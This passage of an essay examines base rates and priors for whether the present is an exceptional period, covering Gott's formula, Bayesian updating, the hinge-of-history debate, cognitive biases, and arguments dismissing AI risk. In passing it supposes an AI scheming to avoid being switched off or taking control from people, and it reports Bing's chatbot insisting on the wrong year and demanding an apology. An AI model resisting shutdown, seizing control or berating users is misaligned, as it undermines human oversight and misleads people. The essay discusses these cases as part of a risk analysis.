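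That last step is weaker than his objection to deBoer. Output has risen about 400-fold since Roman times, so a tripling makes up nearly a fifth of logarithmic growth over that period. But farming began thousands of years before Rome, so only one of the two revolutions falls within it. If the count starts with early hunters instead, Hanson's estimates imply about 27 doublings of output. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, or 6% of the total, so two revolutions give about 12%. Both results are below 30% but still hundreds of times deBoer's 0.033%. They also assume that the next lifetime will bring as much growth as deBoer's has.

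DeBoer answered in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that ordinary times are more likely than extraordinary ones by definition. He added that, by Alexander's reasoning, someone living in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their time was extraordinary. But those people would arguably have been right, because Britain was industrialising in the 1810s and the other two decades fall within the period from about 1830 to 1970, which deBoer considers far more consequential than the present. Extraordinary times are rare by definition only if "extraordinary" means "unlike the times around them". Several periods in a row can be extraordinary if the word means that people's way of life changes a great deal.

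### What has lasted, and for how long

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a formula that turns the Copernican principle into a forecast. He explains it in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007). Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its existence. The chance is 95% that this moment falls in neither the first fortieth of its life nor the last. If exactly one-fortieth has passed, the time remaining is 39 times as long as the time so far. If thirty-nine fortieths have passed, the time remaining is 1/39 as long. So with 95% confidence, something that has lasted a time $T$ will last between $T/39$ and $39T$ more. The same reasoning gives the chance that it lasts at least $x$ more years:

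$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+x}$$

The answer depends on what one takes to have lasted:

| What has lasted | Time so far | Time remaining, with 95% confidence | Chance of ending within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human species | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.015% |
| Economic growth of a few per cent a year | About 200 years | 5 to 7,800 years | 13% |

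The first row is more reassuring than the second, so people can choose whichever fits what they already hope or expect. But the rows concern different events, since steady growth could end without anyone dying. The second is closer to what a level zero futurist has in mind, because societies in which most people have paid jobs and elect their governments are at most a few centuries old. It also nearly agrees with Laplace's rule, which gave a 25% chance that steady growth will end in the next seventy years, compared with 26% from Gott's formula. Neither method shows whether growth would end by slowing down or by speeding up.

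Gott tested the formula on 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his article appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all of them within the predicted range. For the world leaders then in power, the formula was right in 295 of the 312 cases decided so far. These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the upper limit of each range is 1,521 times the lower limit.

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a deeper objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), arguing that Gott's reasoning works only for something whose age one doesn't yet know. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. Someone who walks into a two-hour film at a random moment is equally likely to arrive in the first half or the second. But if they learn that 110 minutes have passed, they know that ten remain, while Gott's formula gives an even chance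 of at least 110 more. Caves would use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale.

Gott replies that he uses his formula when he doesn't know the time scale, and he accepts that better information can give a narrower range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The constitutional two-term limit and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. The formula also leaves out what is known about how quickly AI is improving, so for AI it is at most a starting point.

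### How evidence changes a low prior

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move someone from a starting point. In terms of odds, it is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the time is exceptional}}{\text{chance of the evidence if the time is ordinary}}$$

Suppose the prior chance that the present is exceptional is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. Then we find evidence that is 500 times likelier in an exceptional time than in an ordinary one. The odds become 500 to 999, and the probability is

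$$\frac{500}{500 + 999} \approx 0.33$$

As an example, history might have 1,000 periods, one of them exceptional. If the evidence always appears in the exceptional period and in one out of every 500 ordinary ones, it will also appear in about two ordinary periods. A person who sees the evidence is therefore in one of about three periods, one of which is exceptional.

With other priors and other evidence, the same calculation gives:

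| Prior | Evidence 5 times likelier | 50 times likelier | 500 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 (deBoer's corrected figure) | 0.2% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 6.8% (the share of all people born who are alive) | 27% | 78% | 97% |

The next point of dispute is how strong the evidence is. A reader of deBoer's post objected that the low rate of plane crashes is no comfort once a wing has come off, and compared nuclear weapons to the missing wing. Alexander notes that only about 0.05% of people are born in Los Angeles, but says a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should ignore that number. In both examples, the evidence outweighs the low starting odds because it would be almost impossible in the ordinary case.

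Much of the evidence about AI, such as companies excited about a new product, worried experts and quick progress in a single technology, is also found in ordinary times. If one ordinary period in ten had a technology that looked as promising as AI does now, this evidence could be at most ten times as likely in an exceptional period as in an ordinary one. It would then raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to no more than about 1%. We also can't multiply the odds again for every news story, because ten reports of the same breakthrough are hardly better evidence than one.

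### The most influential people who will ever live

The philosopher William MacAskill starts from a far lower prior. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), he considers whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. MacAskill defines a person's influence as how much good they could expect to do by using a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. He wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it.

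MacAskill's rule is that, before looking at the evidence, people should treat themselves as random members of the population. In a population of $n$ people, the chance of being among the $m$ with the most of any quality is $m/n$. A person in Scotland, for instance, has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its hundred funniest people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may follow, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

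Raising 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim is true. By comparison, MacAskill puts the figure at around 3 for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. He thinks informal arguments about AI or extinction can't be anywhere near strong enough. He also finds the claim "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the likeliest explanation is that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, people who conclude that they are among the most influential ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. MacAskill's example of how important the present can seem is Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who called its chance to conquer its rivals "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (This is an awkward example, because Qin did conquer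 them and unify China.)

MacAskill's tiny prior doesn't apply to most forecasts of transformative AI. Someone can expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution while allowing that a later generation could matter more. A civilisation that lasts a billion years might go through hundreds of such revolutions, and living through one would be unremarkable. The prior does count against the much stronger claim that the arrival of superintelligence will decide the whole future, a view MacAskill attributes to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

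Even for that claim, MacAskill accepts evidence that should greatly raise the probability. Humanity still lives on one planet, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last ten thousand years (the calculation Karnofsky also uses). If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is a time of unusually fast growth, he reasons, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential ten thousand years. But he thinks this evidence favours the next few thousand years in general, not people alive now. Later generations will also know more. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would probably have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it.

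Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, disputes the prior itself in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill builds a vast future population into the claim, but Parfit and others call the present decisive because humanity may not survive it. Let $N$ be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If $N$ is uncertain, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of $1/N$, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people follow. Then

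$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10^{18}} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

This probability is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that no generation will follow this one. It is still small, but only because most people wouldn't be among the top million even in a decisive generation. The chance that this generation is the most influential from now on is at least 10%, since a last generation has no successors to compete with.

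Mogensen's 10% is an illustration, and someone who thinks extinction is much less likely will get a much lower prior. But they have to defend that estimate with evidence about nuclear war, pandemics or AI, because counting future people already assumes that there will be some. Mogensen also notices that if influence has grown with knowledge, as MacAskill argues, then people today are the most influential so far, which is very unlikely in advance under MacAskill's own rule.

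### When evidence is enough

The argument from ordinary times does show that people who expect an upheaval need evidence. They should be able to point to something that would rarely appear in an ordinary period, and should allow for the chance that they have misread it. DeBoer asks for no more than this when he states his principle.

The argument can't show that no evidence would be enough to overcome a low prior. Any particular order of 52 cards has a chance of about 1 in $10^{68}$, yet someone who sees the cards laid out on a table can be nearly certain of their order. A resident of Manchester in the 1810s who began with deBoer's prior of 1 in 3,000 could still have found evidence of an exceptional time by counting the new cotton mills. MacAskill's view has changed considerably since 2020. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce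 a century of technological progress in a few years. A section of an interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, is titled "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

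## Whether the expectation rests on evidence or on bias

People can assign a low prior to upheaval because they have counted past cases, or out of habit. Critics of the level zero view often suspect that its holders never weighed evidence and simply picture the world they know. Psychologists have found several biases that seem to support this suspicion. But most of their experiments concern personal choices, mental arithmetic or people's ideas about themselves, so applying the findings to forecasts about society requires further argument.

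### Keeping what is already there

Status quo bias, in its original sense, is about choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in their first year of an MBA, and paid them nothing. One question asked them to imagine inheriting a large sum of money and choosing among four investments. Other students read that the inheritance was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost next to nothing. When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47% chose municipal bonds. When it was in something else, 21% did. Among students who inherited cash, the figure was 32%. (These groups were small, and only 19 students saw the version with the bonds.)

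Two rough equations summarise the results. If a share $N$ of students choose an option when none of the options is the existing one, then

$$\text{share when it is the existing option} = 0.17 + 0.83N$$

$$\text{share when another option is the existing one} = 0.83N$$

When an option is already in place, about 59% of students choose it if half would have chosen it otherwise. About 25% choose it if a tenth would have otherwise, so unpopular options gain the most.

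In another question, the students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. Each student read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, and the three groups gave it an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. A difference of 200,000 in the earlier allocation therefore changed their decision by only about 47,000. They also paid attention to what the town and the farmers needed.

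The effect seems to be real. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions twice, once with 311 Americans recruited online and once with 316, and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

None of these people were predicting anything, though. In the question closest to forecasting, students leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years. They had a forecast of business conditions for each year and could change the fleet at no cost. Of the 28 students whose forecast went from good to bad, 79% kept the same fleet. Status quo bias may therefore explain why a government that accepts a forecast of upheaval does nothing about it, but it is a weaker explanation of why someone would reject the forecast.

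People's bias toward the status quo can even make no-change forecasts more accurate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners suggested scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the winding plan of the old town. A forecast that the new town would look like the old one would have been right because of the residents' bias. The same may be true of forecasts that parliaments or the working week will last, since they last partly because people prefer to keep them. The bias doesn't make forecasts more accurate for things nobody chooses, such as how fast a virus spreads, or for things a few people can change without asking everyone else.

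### Growth that looks slower than it is

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, summarises the result and gives an example. An index starts at 3 in 1971 and roughly multiplies by 2.7 each year, to 7, 20, 55 and then 148. By 1980 it will reach 22,026, which many readers find hard to believe.

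If the true series grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ each year, people continue it as though the factor were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\alpha$ differs from person to person but is usually close to 1. For most people, $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example $b$ is 1. Taking $\alpha$ as exactly 1, a typical person who sees the numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year and predicts about 400 for 1980. From a graph, the prediction would be about 180.

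People do much better when the same process is shown as a decline, for example as land per person instead of population. Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht. Among those who predicted a future value, the median $\beta$ was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about right. Much of the error therefore depends on how the numbers are presented, and doesn't require believing that the world will stay as it is.

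The pandemic led researchers to repeat the experiments with infections. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people how many cases there would be after thirty days if an outbreak began with 974. Some people read a daily growth rate and others a doubling time:

| Speed of spread | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of people with biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
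| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Familiarity with the subject didn't remove the bias. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* still badly underestimated epidemic curves while the news was full of them, though they did far better with logarithmic charts. More data doesn't help either, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that their 521 participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. People also don't notice their errors. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants with money at stake strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

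A short explanation changes people's guesses. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, some participants first read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates then curved more than those of people who hadn't read the explanation.

This bias would lead someone to expect too little change, but not to expect none. A median answer of 5,000 is still five times the number of cases at the start. The error is also much larger when growth is fast. Someone who extends 2% economic growth in a straight line for 24 years gets an economy 1.48 times as large, instead of 1.61 times. When growth is tenfold a year, as it was for a time in the computing used for the largest AI experiments, a straight line through the first year's increase gives a 28-fold rise after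 three years instead of a 1,000-fold one. Intuition about AI is therefore much less reliable than intuition about the economy, at least for people who don't do the calculation.

Guessing low can also be sensible, because most exponential growth levels off, and people who have seen this happen may lower their estimates accordingly. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, so a low guess in the experiment was a mistake. Outside the laboratory, the main question is usually whether something will stop the trend.

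### Expecting to stay the same person

A third bias looks closest to the level zero view, because it concerns how much people expect to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked participants how much these had changed in the past ten years, would change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They also offered too much money for future chances to enjoy things they currently like.

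The obvious weakness is that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, notes that their claim would be easier to believe with data on how much people actually changed. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap between remembered and predicted change could arise even if their predictions are accurate.

Berreby, writing for Big Think, reports a subtler objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone who expects to change a lot in ten years can still correctly answer "no" each time when asked in turn whether they will have a different favourite food, band, hobby, best friend and kind of holiday. If each change has a 40% chance and the five are independent, "no" is the better answer to each question, yet the chance of at least one change is 92%. Answering "no" to all five therefore doesn't mean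 predicting that nothing will change. According to Berreby, only the personality part of the research compared past and future change in the same terms.

Even if the illusion exists, it may not extend to society. SciTechDaily quotes the psychologist Leaf Van Boven as saying that people don't hold this belief about others. If people expect others to change, the illusion can't explain why they would expect the world to stay the same. Other psychologists suggest that people are just reluctant to predict what they can't know. That explanation would also apply to society, but it describes people who decline to forecast, whereas a level zero futurist makes a forecast.

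### How four technologies become none

Peter de Blanc independently made an argument much like Ellenberg's about technology. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, he considers four inventions that might arrive within a century: molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom), faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. A forecaster who knows little about physics gives each a 20% chance. When asked to describe the future, the forecaster includes only what seems more likely than not, and so leaves out all four.

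But if the four are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The forecaster's picture is the single most likely future, and it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

A better-informed forecaster gives molecular manufacturing 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. The expected number of inventions is the same for both people, since $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ and $0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.8$. Only their pictures differ:

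| | Poorly informed | Better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions in the picture | 0 | 1 |
| Expected number of inventions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of none | 41% | 27% |
| Chance of exactly one | 41% | 66% |
| Chance of two or more | 18% | 7% |

De Blanc uses this to explain why people seem to move up Yudkowsky's scale of future shock as they learn more. A rational person can't expect their estimate to rise, because they would then raise it at once. On his account, learning concentrates the probability on fewer inventions, without necessarily raising the total amount of change that people expect. Some of these inventions then pass 50%, and people include them in their picture of the future.

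The objection that shock levels describe emotion, not belief, applies here too, since people can reasonably expect to become calmer about an idea. One commenter added that people at high levels regard every step up as an improvement, while people at low levels think the same of every step down, so the direction in which beliefs move doesn't show who is right. Another saw nothing irrational in predicting how someone less informed will change their mind. These are good objections to using Yudkowsky's scale, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the scale.

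The assumption of independence matters more. If all four inventions depended on the same scientific breakthrough, they might arrive together or not at all, and the chance of at least one could be as low as 20%. The rounding error is largest when many unrelated inventions could each change the world. With ten independent inventions at 20% each, a forecast that includes none of them has only an 11% chance of being right.

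The argument is weaker for a single technology, which is why de Blanc himself exempts superhuman intelligence. Someone who gives it a 20% chance and pictures a future without it has an 80% chance of being right. They make a mistake only if they then plan as if the 20% chance were zero.

De Blanc offers no evidence that people form their expectations by rounding probabilities down. A commenter doubted that they do, because most people have never considered these technologies. Asking people how probable they think the technologies are should distinguish these cases. A level zero futurist who answers "20%" has been rounding, while one who answers "one in a thousand" does expect continuity. Someone who has never thought about the question will probably have no number to give, and so can't have rounded it down.

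### What professional foresight blames

Some of the people who study possible futures for governments and companies, a practice known as foresight, have examined why their field goes wrong. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), attributes failed predictions to status quo bias, linear thinking, "exclusionary" thinking (the assumption that a new thing must replace an old one), emotions such as fear and hope, missing knowledge, and policies that prevented what people had predicted.

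EUISS lists status quo bias first, but its examples don't fit the level zero view well. One is the belief, popular around the time of the Arab uprisings of 2011, that China would become democratic. Another is the prediction, based on rising divorce rates, that marriage would disappear. EUISS calls these status quo bias because forecasters gave too much weight to whatever was happening at the time. But both predicted major change, so a level zero futurist would have rejected them. A no-change forecast from the 1960s would still have been badly wrong about marriage, because marriage rates fell by about half before settling in the 1990s.

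The review's example of linear thinking is a clearer failure of a trend forecast. In 1983, an article warned that if the pace of the previous twenty years continued, 97.1% of American wives aged 25 to 44 would work within fifteen years, the same rate as husbands. According to EUISS, the rate levelled off at 60% in the early 1990s.

EUISS looked only at predicted changes that failed to happen and deliberately left out events that forecasters missed, such as Brexit, so its list can't show whether people predict too much change or too little. The list, published before COVID-19, gives fear of pandemics as an example of excessive pessimism, citing the swine flu. It also predicts that computer translation "will always require input from a human translator". Its more useful conclusion is that people find it easier to think of new inventions than to foresee how others will respond to them. For example,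 text messages began as a minor feature and succeeded at once, while Google's smart glasses failed. This supports the expectation that AI will spread slowly and unevenly more than it supports the expectation of no change.

A blog post published by Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government foresight unit, but giving its author's own views, offers a different diagnosis. In *Non-Linearities and Futures Thinking*, Nee (2024) begins with a 1980 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, when it actually had 109 million. Nee suspects that McKinsey assumed roughly linear growth, though he admits that nobody can be sure.

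He then describes a bar with 100 possible customers, each of whom has a 50% chance of coming in any week. If 60 or more turn up, people find it too crowded, and each customer's chance of coming falls to 40% for the following week only. In his simulation, attendance stayed around 50 for most of 100 weeks but twice collapsed to about 30. The bartender had no reason to expect the first collapse, having watched 57 ordinary weeks before it.

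Nee's run was unusually eventful. Under his rule, attendance should fall to 30 or below only about once in 1,400 weeks, compared with once in 25,000 if crowding had no effect. This rarity strengthens his point, because even ten years of careful records would probably not reveal the danger. The bartender is drawing a reasonable conclusion from what he has seen, not showing bias, and he is right nearly every week. However, the bar usually recovers a week later, so such a drop is hardly the kind of break that ends a way of life. Nee himself says that futures thinking, unlike forecasting, prepares organisations for things that might happen without estimating how likely they are.

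Jim Dator's four images of the future serve a similar purpose. They are continuation, collapse, discipline (a society that organises itself around limits or shared values) and transformation, in which new technology or new beliefs end the present way of life. Someone who has only pictured continuation has to think through the other three. An introduction to the field published by BBVA OpenMind, which uses a method derived from Dator's school, instead lists five common images, none of which has things staying as they are: progress through technology, collapse, a world in balance with nature, a global free market, and a return to simpler times.

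These lists help people notice possibilities they have left out, which is the failure de Blanc's commenter described, but they don't show how likely each possibility is. Continuation is one of four images, but that doesn't give it a 25% chance, just as listing three kinds of collapse wouldn't make collapse more likely. According to the introduction, planners look one to five years ahead and futures researchers five to fifty. Assuming continuity may therefore work well for planners over the periods they deal with, and fail only when they apply it to 2050.

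### Biases toward expecting change

People who predict upheaval have biases too. Vivid scenarios misled Tetlock's forecasters, and EUISS names hope and fear as other sources of bias. In 1966, *Time* magazine expected that by 2000 only a tenth of the population would work and that all viral and bacterial diseases would be gone. In 2005, British Telecom's futurology department predicted that by 2015 AI would be sitting in parliament and teaching children.

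Money can also encourage such forecasts. A company raising funds to build AI benefits if investors believe that AI will change everything, and consultants who help clients prepare for disruption have little to sell if none is coming. But a firm whose product AI might replace would prefer its shareholders to expect continuity. None of the experiments measures the balance of these pressures, which probably differs among AI researchers, journalists and the general public.

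Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. A man who keeps his savings in the same bank out of laziness may still have the safest bank in the country. But bias does affect how much other people can learn from the belief. Suppose 80% of people would expect the future to resemble the present whether or not an upheaval was coming. By Bayes' rule, discovering that 80% do expect it shouldn't change anyone's mind, because that finding is equally likely in both cases. A chief executive who would predict a revolution whether or not one was coming provides just as little information.

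The charge of bias therefore weakens an appeal to common sense, or to how strange the alternatives sound, but not the statistical case for no-change forecasts. Meese and Rogoff's rule of repeating today's exchange rate beat the economists' models, and a forecaster's habits and fears don't affect what a fixed rule predicts. The motives of people who cite the figures on long-run growth don't change those figures either. A critic who thinks the figures mislead has to find the fault in the data or in the extrapolation.

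## How expecting continuity is used to dismiss AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that very capable AI systems will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Someone who expects the future to resemble the present has no reason to worry about it, because either outcome would be a far larger change than the level zero view allows. But people who dismiss AI risk rarely say they expect continuity. They point to history, to how little anyone can foresee, or to the character of the people giving the warnings, and it is often unclear whether their arguments depend on the level zero view.

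One way to test whether an argument for dismissing AI risk depends on the level zero view is to suppose that AI will transform most people's work and make many of the decisions that people now make. If the argument is just as strong on that supposition, it doesn't depend on the view.

### Nothing like this has happened before

In *AI risks* (2023), a blogger sorts dangerous things into two lists. Fire, smallpox, hippos and asteroids can kill people without any human help, while knives, opiates and grand pianos are dangerous only when people use them badly. The blogger puts AI with the knives, for these reasons:

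1. Computers have become vastly better at human skills such as chess, drawing and writing.
2. No computer has resisted its users at any point along the way.
3. If cleverness alone produced dangerous desires, some resistance should have appeared by now.
4. So much cleverer computers will probably still be tools.

The blogger imagines a graph of AI's misbehaviour against its cleverness, in which the line has stayed flat as AI became cleverer than seagulls, sharks and hippos. The blogger concedes that nobody should extend a straight line forever, but sees no evidence of a bend.

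This argument extrapolates the trend in AI's abilities but assumes that its behaviour won't change. The blogger isn't a level zero futurist, because they are prepared to believe that AI will become a hundred times better at conversation, and they accept that it could kill everyone by going wrong the way a nuclear power plant might. Obedient machines could also transform most people's work without contradicting the argument. But the argument gets much weaker if AI systems start to make decisions for themselves. A program that can't plan can't scheme to avoid being switched off, so its obedience is poor evidence of how a program that can plan would behave. Someone who predicted in February 2020 that hospitals would stay quiet because their intensive-care beds were empty would have made the same mistake.

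The record also showed some change by March 2023. The blogger's list of computers' new skills includes saying "I'm a good Bing", which echoes an exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrongly insisted that the year was 2022 and asked the user to apologise.

Scott Alexander considers a broader version of the argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed humanity, so the base rate looks like 0%. Alexander counters with a different reference class, the dozen or so times that a species of early human has given rise to a more intelligent one. He says the newer species wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate looks like 100%. Laplace's rule of succession would change these estimates to about 1% (1/102) and 93% (13/14).

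He calls this game "reference class tennis" and doesn't think anyone can win it. His own reference class is shaky, because no early human species built its successor and some may have evolved into the next. But anyone who compares AI to past inventions has to explain why it is more like a plough than like a new species. Ploughs don't make decisions, so the comparison is right if people will go on making them, but that is the part of the level zero view that the argument was supposed to support.

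### Earlier alarms were false

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and used to lead AI research at Meta, argues from history. In a public debate on AI in 2023, he said that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press because it would lose control of doctrine, and that the Ottoman Empire banned printing and may have declined faster as a result. He reasons that people have often raised alarms about new technologies that turned out to be good for the world, that AI is another such technology, and that the alarms about it are therefore probably wrong too.

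LeCun gave a similar answer in Time's *Yann LeCun* to criticism of Meta for giving its AI models away, which one Stanford researcher had compared to leaving grenades in a grocery store. He replied that such models had been available for several years without causing a wave of disinformation, cyberattacks or new pathogens, and that the printing press had also helped people with bad intentions. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the argument to jobs. It treats the fear of mass unemployment as the best example of how exaggerated alarm leads to bad policy.

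Printing is an odd example for anyone who expects no change, because the Church feared losing control of doctrine and, within a century of Gutenberg, had lost it across much of northern Europe. Cowen, who also opposes the alarm about AI, thinks the press helped cause the Wars of Religion. Socrates may also have been right that writing would weaken memory, since people who can look things up have less reason to memorise them. The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* argues that several old alarms proved correct. Most people today would still rather have books than not, but that is a judgment about whether the change was good overall, and the people who raised the alarm had correctly predicted the change.

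LeCun's three examples are also a poor sample. Alarms that now sound silly make better anecdotes than alarms that proved correct, such as doctors' warnings in the 1920s about lead in petrol. To get a base rate, someone would have to list the alarms first and then check how each turned out.

LeCun's historical argument allows for enormous changes in how people live, so it doesn't depend on the whole level zero view. But it does depend on people staying in charge of the technology, as they did with books. LeCun expects this for a separate reason, which is that he thinks engineers can build controllable AI systems. The examples of Socrates and printing are unnecessary if he is right about that, and give no reassurance if he is wrong.

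### The future is too uncertain to act on

In a 2023 essay that The Free Press republished from his blog, Cowen begins by rejecting the level zero view. He thinks nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with the United States dominant and no radical technological change. AI will end that period, he writes, and hardly anyone is ready. His argument against worrying about extinction goes roughly like this:

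1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.
2. AI is a change of the same kind, so nobody can foresee its long-run effects either.
3. Every specific scenario, including extinction, is therefore a distant possibility.
4. The period of stability is ending whatever people do about AI.
5. Earlier technologies of this kind were worth having, so people should go ahead.

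He calls his attitude "radical agnosticism". He thinks long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together. That fits Tetlock's finding that imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely.

Alexander accuses Cowen of what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The outcome would be as uncertain as possible, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred possible outcomes (the aliens are missionaries, the aliens need uranium, the ship is empty) and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't show that the chance of the aliens killing everyone is only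 1%. The outcomes aren't equally likely or equally specific, and thinking of another hundred would lower the estimate to 0.5%.

Alexander's own rule has a similar fault. He says people who know nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Someone who divides the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" then gets 50% for extinction. Someone equally ignorant who divides it into extinction, serious but lesser harm, and no serious harm has just as much reason to say 33%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability. Alexander's estimate at the time was also 33%, but he based it on having thought about the question at length. He complained that Cowen had given no number.

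Cowen replied the same week, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that this was a "gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored the main point, that AI development is happening anyway. Several companies already have the models, consumers like them, armies and businesses want them, and China would continue if America stopped. He also accused Alexander of ignoring Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't assign probabilities at all, and the work of Friedrich Hayek, an economist who stressed how little any planner can know about a society. He doubted that anyone could make AI much safer before seeing more of it. Alexander mentions in *Open Thread 270* that the two went on arguing, partly about whether he had misunderstood the essay.

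The reply makes Cowen's position more reasonable but also changes it. Whether anyone can stop AI and whether AI is dangerous are separate questions, and a person could accept the argument about China and still put the chance of extinction at 33%. Cowen inferred that governments won't act from how little panic there was in Washington in March 2023, which assumes that politics will stay the same. If nobody can stop AI, making it safe is more important. Cowen accepts this to some extent, since he has funded research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

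Cowen's argument passes the test, because he already supposes that AI will change nearly everything. He relies on the belief that large technological changes are good on balance and will continue to be, rather than on continuity. That belief is also a forecast, and he makes it with some confidence ("considerably outweigh") while denying that anyone can foresee the results. He could compare himself to an investor who expects a broad portfolio to rise without knowing which shares will do well, but investors have thousands of past cases to draw on, while he has only a few, such as fire and printing.

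Other people do return to the level zero view when they appeal to uncertainty. Someone who says the future is too uncertain to plan for, and then plans for a future like the present, is treating one uncertain scenario as certain. On Cowen's principles, a future like the present is also a distant possibility.

### Science fiction and the wrong sort of people

Many people reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity without considering the arguments for it. *Thinking About AI*, a post that takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that the idea sounds absurd to most people and that its believers seem weird and a bit like a cult, so people dismiss it or soon forget it. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) encourages this reaction. He says AI is not killer robots that spring to life and murder everyone, as in the movies, and that people own and control it "like any other technology".

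Films need villains, so a scenario's resemblance to a film is a good reason to doubt details such as a robot's hatred of its makers, but not to doubt that a large change will happen. Science fiction writers have imagined so many futures that almost any real one will resemble some of their stories, as the smartphone resembles Asimov's telephone screen. People who rule out everything that sounds like science fiction are left with a future like the present. Dismissing AI risk as science fiction therefore depends on the level zero view, because it uses the present as the standard of what is realistic.

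Alexander's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) describes *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a 1733 novel by the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden that imagines a future much like his present. People in 1999 send letters back in time to Madden's day, mainly to tell their ancestors that Catholics are still bad. They have no new technology, and politics is much the same, except that the Tatars have taken Constantinople.

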